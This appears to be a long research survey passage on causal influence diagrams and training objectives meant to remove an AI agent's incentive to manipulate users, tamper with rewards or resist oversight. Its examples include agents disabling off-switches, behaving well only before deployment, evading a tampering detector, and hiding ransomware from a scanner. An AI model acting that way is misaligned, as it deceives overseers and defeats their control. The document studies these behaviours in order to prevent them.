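Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's *original* opinions, instead of for real clicks. In the example, tomorrow's clicks then count as 0.5 whichever post the system shows, so post A scores higher, 1.0 to 0.9. On the graph, this change removes the arrow from influenced opinions to the utility node, so no directed path runs from the posts through those opinions to the utility. The company gets 0.2 fewer real clicks per user as a result.

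Either the incentive or the manipulation can occur without the other. If post B earned 0.3 clicks today and 0.6 tomorrow, a system rewarded for real clicks would show A, by 1.0 to 0.9, and leave the user's opinion unchanged. The instrumental control incentive would still exist, because showing A to a user who held the opinion that B produces would earn 1.1. Conversely, if B earned 0.6 today under the redesigned reward, the system would show B, by 1.1 to 1.0, and the user's opinion would shift as a side effect, even though the system gained nothing from the shift.

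It also depends on the predictor estimating what the original user would click on, excluding the effect of posts the user has seen since. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor on how many clicks each post gets when users see that post on its own.

### Sound and complete criteria

The graphical tests are useful because Everitt and colleagues proved that they are sound and complete. A test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive for a graph, no model with that graph has the incentive. It is complete if, whenever it does not rule out the incentive, at least one model with that graph has it. Improving on a sound and complete test therefore requires information beyond the graph.

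Both proofs for the instrumental control incentive are short. To prove soundness, suppose there is no directed path from the decision through $X$ to the utility. Then either the decision cannot affect $X$, or $X$ cannot affect the utility. In both cases, giving $X$ the value it would have had under another decision leaves the utility unchanged, so there is no incentive.

To prove completeness, Carey and colleagues take any graph with such a path and construct a model for it. Every variable is 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all the others are 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal decision is 1, with utility 1. If $X$ instead takes the value it would have had under decision 0, which is 0, the rest of the path copies that value and the utility is 0. This differs from the optimal utility of 1, so the model has the incentive.

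A graph is said to "admit" an incentive because the same proof shows only that at least one model with that graph has the incentive. The system being designed may be a different model. For example, if tomorrow's clicks were 0.5 whatever the user thought, the recommender could have the same graph but no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the graph can overstate incentives, and hoped that such cases would be rare. They cited a theorem by Christopher Meek, which shows that when a graph allows two variables to be dependent, they are dependent under almost all probability distributions. They expected that this result could be adapted to incentives, but that seems unlikely for value of information without some qualification. Suppose one post earns many more clicks than any other, whatever the user's opinions are. Learning the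 opinions is then worth nothing, and remains worth nothing if every probability in the model changes slightly. The graph therefore admits value of information where none exists across whole ranges of models.

Engineers can also choose the exceptional case on purpose. Koen Holtman designed an agent with a safety layer that adds a balancing term to the reward whenever people update the agent's reward function, so that the agent is indifferent to the update. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Holtman drew a causal influence diagram of this agent and found that it fitted the unprotected baseline agent equally well, because the safety layer changed only the numbers in the model, which the diagram does not show.

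A missing path is therefore much stronger evidence than a path that is present. If the graph is right, a missing path means that the incentive does not exist. When there is a path, someone still has to look at the quantities, because the criteria don't distinguish an incentive worth a thousandth of a click from one worth a thousand clicks.

### Comparing safety proposals

By 2019, researchers had proposed several ways to build a safe and highly capable AI system, each described in different terms. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew the main proposals as diagrams in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* so that readers could compare them arrow by arrow.

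In two of the proposals, an agent learns what a person wants, but their causal diagrams differ. In *reward modelling*, the person gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, and a model trained on that feedback computes the reward. There is a path from the agent's actions through the feedback to later rewards, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the feedback, and the agent could gain by tampering with it. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the person and the agent act in the same environment, and the agent has to infer the person's goals from what the person does. The agent never sees the reward, which comes directly from the person's actual preferences, so misleading the person does not change how it is calculated. Neither diagram has an arrow from the agent to the person's preferences. The missing arrow amounts to an assumption that the agent cannot change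 what the person wants, which the recommender example gives some reason to doubt.

A system that only answers questions can still be unsafe if its answer can affect the outcome, because there is then a path from the answer to the world state to the reward. For example, a trusted system asked about a share price could predict that it will be zero in a week, frighten investors into selling, and collect the reward for a correct forecast. Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" avoids this by tossing a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer, but the reward is zero whatever happens, which cuts the arrow into the reward. On tails, the system is rewarded by comparing its answer with the real outcome, but nobody reads the answer, which cuts the arrow from the answer to the world. The system therefore never has both a reason and an opportunity to influence the world on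 the same question.

The comparison also covers debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and the one that convinces the judge earns the reward. The judgement lies on the path from each system's statements to its reward, so each has an instrumental control incentive on the judgement, at least if one treats its opponent as fixed. Debate needs that incentive to work. The diagram is the same whether a debater wins by exposing an error or by misleading the judge, so it took experiments to find out which of the two the training would encourage.

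All these conclusions depend on the assumptions that somebody knows the graph and that the agent is optimal, makes a single decision, and pursues the utility in the diagram.

### Whether the graph is right

The soundness theorem gives reliable conclusions about a real system only if the diagram has the right arrows. Players have got Super Mario World to run arbitrary code by pressing a particular sequence of buttons, and few people would have included an arrow from the buttons to the program that keeps the score in a diagram of the game. Everitt and colleagues reply that the designers of an AI system usually know much of its causal structure, because they chose what it observes and what it is rewarded for. When they are unsure, they can quickly repeat the analysis for several possible graphs, and the working group has written a Python library, PyCID, that checks the criteria automatically.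 Value of control also helps, because it identifies the variables that an agent would exploit if it found a route the designers had missed, and which therefore need extra protection.

The choice of nodes matters as much as the choice of arrows. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* gives an example from reinforcement learning. If one node stands for the whole state of the world, the diagram does not separately show the mechanism that computes the reward. If the reward function has its own node, the diagram shows an incentive to tamper with it. Neither diagram is wrong, but an analyst who had never thought of reward tampering would have no reason to draw the more detailed one.

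*Counterfactual control incentives*, by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, describes a case in which a variable missing from the graph makes the repair of the recommender fail. A mobile game matches new players with stronger opponents who carry an expensive weapon. The new player loses, decides that the weapon was the reason, and buys it. To remove the incentive to match players this way, the company rewards the matching system for predicted purchases, calculated from the player's *original* ranking of the weapons. But if the weapon is a mace, a player who watches an opponent use it comes to value maces more and also learns how to fight with one. The ranking and the skill always change together in the data, so a predictor can attribute the purchases to either and fit the data equally well. If it attributes them to the skill, using the original ranking makes no difference, and the system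 keeps matching new players with opponents who carry maces.

In their reply to the post, Carey and colleagues agreed that a variable without a control incentive is not safe from the agent's influence. They said they had renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish control as a means from control as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable the designers had protected. Armstrong's argument is stronger. The theorem still holds for the graph as drawn, but the trained predictor uses the player's skill as a proxy for the ranking, so the graph no longer describes the system. Carey and colleagues had already warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice when one variable can act as a proxy for another.

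One commenter suggested treating the player's skill like the ranking, and then doing the same for any other variable that came up, but noted that each step would leave the system less able to sell anything. Eventually, it would be simpler to choose opponents at random. Carey later addressed side effects directly in his thesis by defining "impact incentives", which cover any tendency of an agent to influence a variable, whether or not the influence helps it gain utility.

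### Agents that are not optimal

The definitions above all refer to optimal policies, which real agents rarely have. Everitt and colleagues concede that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but argue that agents approach it as they become more intelligent, so it shows what they strive towards. This defence is reasonable for a theory about future systems, but less helpful for a present system, which may never have tried the manipulative post in training, or may shift a user's opinions through incompetence.

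What an agent tries to do depends on how it learns as well as how well it has learned. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues describe work on agents that people can interrupt or overrule. Some training algorithms, such as evolutionary search, keep whichever policies scored well, so they take every causal route into account, including those by which a policy avoids interruption. The analysis predicts that an agent trained this way will try to disable its off-switch and hide what it is going to do. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, updates its estimates as though the agent will always be free to take its best action next, so it ignores interruptions and does neither. The analysis predicts that a third algorithm, a version of SARSA that learns from the actions as people modified them, will disable the switch but not hide its policy.

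The researchers confirmed these predictions in gridworlds. In one, an agent had to behave well in a simulation before its designers would deploy it. Agents trained by the first kind of algorithm behaved well until deployment and badly afterwards. So the same task can create different incentives under different algorithms. The theory can represent this with a separate diagram for each algorithm, if someone understands the algorithm well enough to draw one.

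### More than one decision

The 2021 theorems cover a single decision by a single agent, but most agents act repeatedly and many have to deal with other agents. Everitt and colleagues describe two workarounds. An analyst can treat the agent's whole policy as one decision, but then cannot tell which action an incentive belongs to, and the method fails if there are several agents. Alternatively, the analyst can study one decision and hold the policies behind all the others fixed, which is often unrealistic because those policies would adapt.

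The single-decision test can miss an incentive. In a common type of reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and there is no directed path from the action through the state of the world to that score. By the test, then, the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. Yet it behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because training adjusts the critic's scores to match the rewards that follow from the state. The test would be valid if the critic were fixed. *Discovering agents* later stated the general condition that the single-decision test applies when nothing else adapts to the change under consideration.

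The working group has since extended parts of the theory. It now has a complete criterion for the value of information of chance nodes when a single agent makes several decisions and remembers enough about earlier ones. In his thesis, Carey studies harder cases without that memory condition. He shows that an observation can matter in many graphs where the best existing test cannot prove it useless, and he calls this a step towards a complete criterion.

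Multi-agent diagrams give each agent its own decision and utility nodes. Everitt and colleagues illustrate them with a shop that sets a full or half price and a customer who might threaten to buy only at half price. The threat is empty if the customer would rather pay full price than go without the product. In the multi-agent diagram, an analyst can rule the threat out by solving the customer's choice separately. This is impossible in the usual game tree, because the customer doesn't know how much stock the shop has and so can't tell apart branches that differ only in stock. The diagrams show how agents' choices depend on one another, but the group's later post still listed general definitions of incentives for several agents as future work.

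### Whether the agent pursues the utility in the diagram

A deployed model often receives no reward, because its designers have frozen it and it simply follows the policy it learned. Everitt and colleagues accept that the agent's utility is then "a kind of fiction", but they defend using it by appealing to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that it is legitimate to treat a system as pursuing a goal if doing so predicts its behaviour well. A recommender that was rewarded for clicks in training will, once frozen, keep choosing posts as if it were still being rewarded, so the incentives in the diagram still predict what it does.

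The choice of utility node is therefore an empirical hypothesis, and goal misgeneralisation can make it false. The agent that followed the anti-expert had been trained on the correct reward. An analyst who used that reward as the diagram's utility would have predicted that the agent would visit the spheres in the right order, because the agent could observe every loss. The analyst could correct the diagram by replacing the reward with "stay close to the other bot", but only after learning of the failure. Kenton and colleagues asked how to find agents and their goals from data without first assuming a utility node.

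## Training objectives that remove an incentive

Designers can remove an instrumental control incentive by breaking the causal path that creates it, often by changing only what training rewards. The recommender, for example, was rewarded for predicted clicks instead of real ones.

DeepMind researchers came to objectives of this kind through the study of reward tampering and through a 2014 proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher outside the company. Christiano proposed that an agent should choose the actions its overseer would approve of instead of pursuing a goal. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues published decoupled approval, an algorithm that drew on both.

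### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Everitt and Hutter credit one remedy for reward tampering to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite all their own code, including the code for their reward. His solution was to have the program simulate possible futures and score each of them with the reward function it has now. Everitt and Hutter call this current-reward-function optimisation. For an agent choosing at step $k$, it changes the objective from

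$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{to}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k),$$

where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\Theta_t$ is the setting of the reward function at that step, and $m$ is the last step. The agent cannot alter $\Theta_k$, which is already fixed, and later settings no longer appear in the sum.

The agent may still have an indirect reason to protect its reward function. If a user changes the function, the agent's later actions will serve the new version and may score badly under the current one. Some agents anticipate this when they plan, while others plan as if they would always serve the current function. Everitt and Hutter compare the two in their grid of rocks and diamonds, where the reward function wrongly favours rocks until the user corrects it. The agent that anticipates the correction avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, while the agent that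 ignores it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds as intended. Designers might still prefer an agent that anticipates changes if they worry more about accidental damage to the reward function than about being able to change it.

Ignoring future changes to the reward function removes an agent's incentive to influence it only under certain assumptions. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

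With this method, the overseer only has to correct the reward function at some point, but gets no help finding the right correction. The agent also doesn't prepare for corrections, so it may carry rocks to the goal area for many steps and then have to carry them out again. An agent that tries to infer what the user really wants can plan for several possible corrections, but its designers have to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the user's wishes. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should have accepted. Everitt and Hutter derived all these results from diagrams without training any agents, and named practical algorithms and experiments as the next step.

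### Approval in place of goals

Christiano worried that a machine with a slightly wrong goal would conceal its mistakes and work against its users. His essay *Approval directed agents* (2014) imagines an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In a 2015 follow-up, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano wrote this as maximising $V(a)$, the extent to which the operator would consider action $a$ good "upon reflection".

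Hugh should give higher ratings to actions that he expects to have better consequences, so Arthur can still act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to Hugh. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best moves. Christiano accepts that this limits Arthur to the lesser of his own ability and Hugh's. But he argues that Arthur only has to *predict* Hugh's ratings, so the imagined Hugh can have hours to think, powerful computers and a staff of assistants. Hugh can also rate much smaller decisions, such as which moves Arthur should look at first, and earlier versions of Arthur can help him oversee later ones.

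The ratings also have to reflect risk. Suppose Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for staying where he is, so he drives. If Hugh instead rates a fatal crossing −1000, the expected rating for driving falls to about −9.

Christiano expected mistakes in such a system to be mild, since an apathetic Hugh would produce a half-hearted Arthur rather than a hostile one. He was less sure that Arthur would be as useful as an agent with a goal unless Hugh was extremely capable. He thought the most important open question was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without giving it internal goals, such as ones that help it predict Hugh. The essay has no experiments, although a 2008 method called TAMER had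 already shown that agents can learn from human approval.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Approval alone does not stop tampering. If an action can alter its own rating, an agent trained on the ratings will learn to take that action. One remedy is for a person to rate each action before the agent takes it, but then the agent has to wait for the person every time. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. In each state $s$, training goes through these steps:

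1. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes action $a$ and only asks about action $k$.
2. Action $a$ leads to a new state $s'$, in which the feedback may be corrupt.
3. The overseer's approval of $k$ is $\delta(s,k)$, but the agent receives $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$, where $c_{s'}$ is the corruption in the new state.
4. The training algorithm uses this reading to change the probability of $k$.

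In the version based on policy gradients, a standard training method, the last step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\bigl(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy $\pi_\theta$, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and the gradient is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes $k$ more likely.

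Suppose the agent can either work, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 points to the next approval reading. If it asks about the action it takes, it sees 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose it samples the action it asks about independently of the action it takes, and tampers half the time. It then sees an average of 1 + 5 = 6 when it asks about working and 0 + 5 = 5 when it asks about tampering. Tampering raises both averages by the same amount, so working still scores 1 point higher. Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected update is the same as with uncorrupted feedback.

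The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the reading whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises its own rating in particular, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is helpful. They also assume that the overseer knows the environment well enough to judge an action's long-term value. Decoupling makes this harder, because the overseer has to judge actions that the agent never took, without seeing their results.

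The algorithm combines Christiano's idea of approval feedback with an idea from the 2017 work on corrupted rewards, that an agent should be able to learn about a state while it is somewhere else. Everitt and Krakovna worked on both the 2017 and 2020 papers, and in the latter Uesato and colleagues thank Christiano for extensive discussions. They analyse the learning rule directly instead of deriving the algorithm from a causal diagram, because they had found that the feedback alone does not determine what an agent learns. Without a correction for how often the agent asks for feedback on each action, their Q-learning version can converge on a policy that tampers, even with the same feedback function.

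### Testing for tampering in REALab

In most simulations, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect, so tampering is impossible. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional environment without such a channel. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the feedback, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block falsifies only the next reading, while moving the other falsifies all later ones.

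Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in this environment. In the main task, an agent gathers small apples worth 1 point each and then stands on a sensor to unlock a door. Taking the 10-point apple behind the door ends the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
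|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL on the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained on the true rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was probably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this rate, although its overseer did not try to penalise tampering.

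The detector's results show the risk of relying on penalties. The detector, a neural network trained to recognise tampering, caught every case when tested on an ordinary RL agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained with the detector's penalty learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off.

Much of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling was added. Among the agents based on Q-learning, switching from ordinary RL to approval with myopic optimisation cut tampering from 78% to 26%, and decoupling cut it further to 12%. The approval agents tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but they did not seek the blocks out, because myopic optimisation gave no value to later opportunities to tamper. The benefit of decoupling therefore depends on how often such opportunities lie on the agent's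 route. Uesato and colleagues expect decoupling to matter more when a single action is large, such as an instruction that sets off a long series of movements.

The overseer in these tests was another neural network, trained beforehand on the true rewards, and each agent took roughly 100 million steps. No person could rate that many actions. The experiment shows that the algorithm works with plenty of accurate approval, but not whether people could provide such approval.

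### Rewarding only some causal paths

In their 2021 progress report, Everitt and colleagues noted that researchers had first developed the remedies for reward tampering without formal causal analysis, yet all of them worked by cutting causal links. So causal diagrams explained those methods only after the fact. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead starts from a causal diagram and derives an objective from it.

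They call part of the world *delicate* if designers find it hard to say what state it should be in and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. The designers choose a default action $\bar a$ and work out how the delicate variables $\mathbf{Z}$ would have developed after it. They then score each possible action $a$ as if the delicate variables had developed in that way:

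$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon) - \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\bar a}(\varepsilon).$$

As before, $\varepsilon$ is a setting of the random factors, and $\pi$ is the policy for later actions. The first term is the utility of $a$ with the delicate variables at their default values, and the second is the utility of the default action. Their difference is the effect of $a$ along the permitted paths. The second term is the same for every $a$, so it doesn't affect which action scores best.

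In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the agent could push them into the river. An agent trained with ordinary RL pushes them in and earns 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and score every plan as if the person stayed on the path. The short way then earns nothing even if the agent pushes the person in, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to changes it had no reason to cause. It has no reason to pull the person out, so the designers would have to reward a rescue separately.

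Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks in a simulation of content recommendation, with the users' preferences as the delicate state. Compared with ordinary training, the new objective slowed preference drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Preferences still drifted, to some extent even when the recommendations were random, because simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

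The method's main assumption, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability, is that the delicate state is safe from an agent that has no reason to change it but may still do so by accident. Under the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only where the graph admits an instrumental control incentive. An agent trained on a path-specific objective therefore doesn't intend to change the delicate state, but if the state is unstable, unintended changes can do just as much damage.

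The same framework covers the earlier methods. Current-reward-function optimisation treats the reward function as delicate and holds it at its present setting. Decoupled approval treats the mechanism that produces the reward as delicate, and replaces the effect of the agent's action on that mechanism with the effect of another action drawn from the same policy. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these methods therefore also assume stability, which nobody had acknowledged. Stability is more plausible for a reward program on an isolated computer than for a person's opinions.

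A path-specific objective doesn't need an overseer to rate actions, but its designers have to draw the graph, decide which parts of the world are delicate, and observe those parts, which is difficult when the parts are beliefs. They also have to estimate what would have happened after the default action. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure this without further assumptions, so in practice they need a simulator or a rough substitute, such as assuming that the delicate parts keep their present values.

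### Feedback on the steps of a maths problem

Two years after the work on decoupled approval, Uesato and Kumar took up process supervision in language models. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022), on which they were joint lead authors with Nate Kushman, compared training with feedback on a model's reasoning steps to training with feedback on only its final answer. The study used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The model wrote out its reasoning under every training method.

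For the purest outcome feedback, the researchers showed the model five worked examples, had it attempt the training problems, and trained it further on the attempts that reached the right answer. For process feedback, they trained it to imitate solutions written by people. They also trained two reward models to score solutions. They trained the outcome reward model to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, and the process reward model on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake.

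At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model. They counted wrong final answers and asked people to check the reasoning behind the correct ones. The *trace error rate* is the share of correct answers with at least one wrong step.

| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Trace errors |
|---|---|---|---|
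| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then RL on the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then RL on the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

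Imitation and training on final answers gave nearly the same share of right answers, although imitation needed hundreds of words or symbols of human writing per problem instead of just the answer. The two methods differed more in the quality of the reasoning. One model trained on final answers derived the right answer, 12 face masks, from the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

The trace error rates are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% rate for training on final answers would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. The 11.4% rate for imitation would be 4.8% and 18.0% under the same criteria. However, the gap between the two methods persisted when a reward model selected the solutions.

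The outcome reward model learned only from final answers, yet its scores agreed with human judgements of the steps more often (85% of the time) than with the correctness of the final answer (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. When the goal is user satisfaction, by contrast, manipulating the user may be an effective way to get a high score.

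This difference matters because the safety argument for process supervision concerns manipulation and tampering. If an assistant's reward depends on a user's overall satisfaction, the assistant can increase its reward by making the user easier to please. If the user rates each action separately, a later change in the user's preferences does not affect the reward for the action that caused it. Uesato and colleagues cite the 2020 papers for the formal argument and describe decoupled approval as "a particularly pure version" of process feedback. Their experiment could not test the argument, because a model solving school problems had no opportunity for manipulation or tampering.

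Process supervision also needs an overseer who understands the work. Developers can optimise the layout of a computer chip by measuring its area and power consumption, but they would need an expert to judge each design decision. Rating every step does not by itself make the feedback independent of outcomes, since a rater can approve the steps that turned out well. The raters in this study saw the whole solution and the correct answer before they marked a step.

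The study used a form of myopic optimisation in its reinforcement learning with the process reward model, treating each step as a separate episode. The model proposed 96 versions of the next step, the highest-scoring one became a training example, and the model continued from that step. MONA later combined this kind of training with approval that an overseer gives before seeing any results.

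## MONA: the training objective and what can be proved about it

MONA is meant to prevent reward hacks that the overseer would not recognise. Farquhar and colleagues change the training so that the agent learns only those long-term strategies that make sense to the overseer at each step. They do not try to make the overseer better at spotting hacks. The method helps with multi-step hacks but not single-step ones.

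### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking single-step when one undesired action is enough to earn a high reward. They call it multi-step when the high return comes from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. A step ends when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could react to.

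A robot vacuum cleaner that rattles its dust sensor is hacking in a single step, because that one action raises the dust count. Emptying its bin onto the floor and vacuuming up the same dust is a multi-step hack, because emptying the bin earns nothing by itself and vacuuming a clean floor collects no dust. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes is also hacking in a single step, so MONA would not stop it.

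The boundary depends on how the designers divide the task. If "empty the bin, then vacuum the hall" counts as one action, the bin trick becomes a single-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, but safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable damage. One turn of a conversation is a natural choice for today's agents. They concede that steps may have to be very short for an agent far more capable than people, and nobody knows how short.

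In a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues state the two assumptions that make it worthwhile to trade multi-step hacks for single-step ones. The first is that single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences, because the agent has fewer options and cannot use an early action to undermine the evaluation of a later one. The second is that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous, because designers can choose steps with limited effects. Both assumptions are plausible, but the second depends on the designers choosing well, since even a single step, such as sending an email, can do lasting harm.

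### The two objectives

Ordinary RL looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return from each state $s_i$:

$$\pi(s_i)=\operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\Bigl(r(s_i,\pi(s_i))+\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Bigr]\Bigr).$$

MONA removes the sum over future steps and adds the overseer's approval of the present action:

$$\pi(s_i)=\operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\bigl(r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i))+r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\bigr).$$

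Here $r^I$ is the instantaneous reward, and $r^A$ is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. Without $r^A$, this would be ordinary RL with γ = 0, and the agent would not learn to take actions whose benefits come only in later steps.

Suppose the robot can tip out its bin for no points and then vacuum up the dust for 20. With γ = 0.9, ordinary RL credits the tipping with 18 points and reinforces it. Under MONA, the tipping earns only what the overseer thinks it is worth, so the overseer doesn't have to suspect the trick, as long as they see no reason why emptying the bin on the carpet would make the flat cleaner. The overseer can see why the robot would cross the flat to clean the kitchen. If they correctly estimate the future value of doing so at 4.05 points, the robot learns to set off for the kitchen instead of cleaning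 the hall for 3.

Farquhar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent that makes money by using a computer and discovers that it can email ransomware. A scanner detects the malicious code. If the developers penalize the agent for each alarm and continue training with ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the code first so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra approval, even if the overseer has never thought about compression. But this works only if compressing and sending are separate steps. If the agent did both in one action, that action would avoid the penalty, and MONA would reinforce it.

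### Two choices that are easy to confuse

MONA combines a choice about what the feedback is based on with a choice about whether training passes later rewards back to earlier steps. Designers can make these choices separately, which gives four kinds of training:

| Basis of the feedback | Later rewards passed back | Each step trained only on its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | Ordinary RL on results | Myopic training on approval given in hindsight |
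| What the overseer expects | Process supervision with ordinary RL | MONA |

People often use "process supervision" for both entries in the bottom row. Farquhar and colleagues argue that feedback on each step does not prevent multi-step hacking if training still passes rewards back to earlier steps. The agent then learns a process that looks good at every step *and* leads to a high final reward, which may be a bad process that is harder to detect.

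Myopic training on approval given in hindsight has a similar weakness, as the safety researcher Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the decoupled approval paper, pointed out in 2020. Suppose that a series of actions manipulates the overseer into admiring the result. An overseer who looks at the whole series before rating it will approve of every action that contributed, and so will pass reward back to the earlier actions even though the training algorithm does not.

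### What the diagrams prove

The paper's main theorem uses causal influence diagrams of the two methods. In these diagrams, $s_i$ is the state that action $a_i$ leads to, whereas in the formulas above it is the state in which the agent chooses. The theorem concerns the agent's incentives when it chooses $a_i$:

- Under ordinary RL, it has an instrumental control incentive on every state $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and every reward $r_i, \dots, r_T$.
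- Under MONA, it has one on $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, but not on any later state or reward.

The proof relies on the criterion from *Agent Incentives*, which requires a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node. Under ordinary RL, every reward from step $i$ onwards is a utility node for $a_i$, and there is a path to each of them:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

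Under MONA, the only utility nodes are $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, and the action affects both through $s_i$. The action still affects later states and rewards, but these have no utility nodes downstream, so those effects don't change the agent's utility.

The negative half of the theorem, which matters for safety, holds for every model with MONA's graph. A particular agent under ordinary RL, however, may lack some of the incentives that its graph allows.

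A MONA agent still has an incentive to increase $r^A_i$, which it can do by convincing a human rater that its current action will turn out well. The objective excludes later rewards, including later approval, so the agent gains nothing by using that action to make the rater easier to please later.

The result also depends on the approval having no other causes in the diagram. If the overseer waits to see what happens before giving approval, the diagram gains an arrow from $s_{i+1}$ to $r^A_i$, and the incentive to control $s_{i+1}$ returns. A less obvious failure occurs if developers regularly retrain an approval model on the outcomes of earlier episodes. The diagram of a single episode would look the same, but the approval model would behave like the critic in actor-critic training, whose scores adapt to later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues rule out this kind of feedback by forbidding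 step rewards calculated backwards from outcomes.

### How well a myopic agent can perform

An agent trained one step at a time sounds severely limited, but Farquhar and colleagues prove that the limit comes from the approval. Let $v_{\pi^*}(s)$ be the expected future reward from state $s$ under an optimal policy $\pi^*$. If the approval for each action is

$$r^A(s_i,a)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,v_{\pi^*}(s_{i+1})\,],$$

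then MONA produces an optimal policy. In each state, the agent picks the action with the best sum of immediate reward and the most that anyone could achieve afterwards. By a standard result due to Richard Bellman, a policy that does this everywhere is optimal.

They call this an existence proof. It shows that MONA can in principle learn any task if someone can supply the approval. But "optimal" here means optimal for the measured reward. Perfect approval would therefore give the robot 18 points for tipping out its bin, because tipping is worth that much to a robot rewarded for dust. The approval that makes MONA as capable as ordinary RL also teaches it the same hacks.

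The other result replaces the optimal policy with the policy of an expert who may make mistakes. If the approval is the expected future reward that the expert would earn from the next state, $\mathbb{E}[v_\pi(s_{i+1})]$, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. Suppose the expert always cleans the hall for 3 points, but would carry on to the kitchen if already halfway there. The approval for setting off to the kitchen is then 4.05, so the agent goes there and outperforms the expert.

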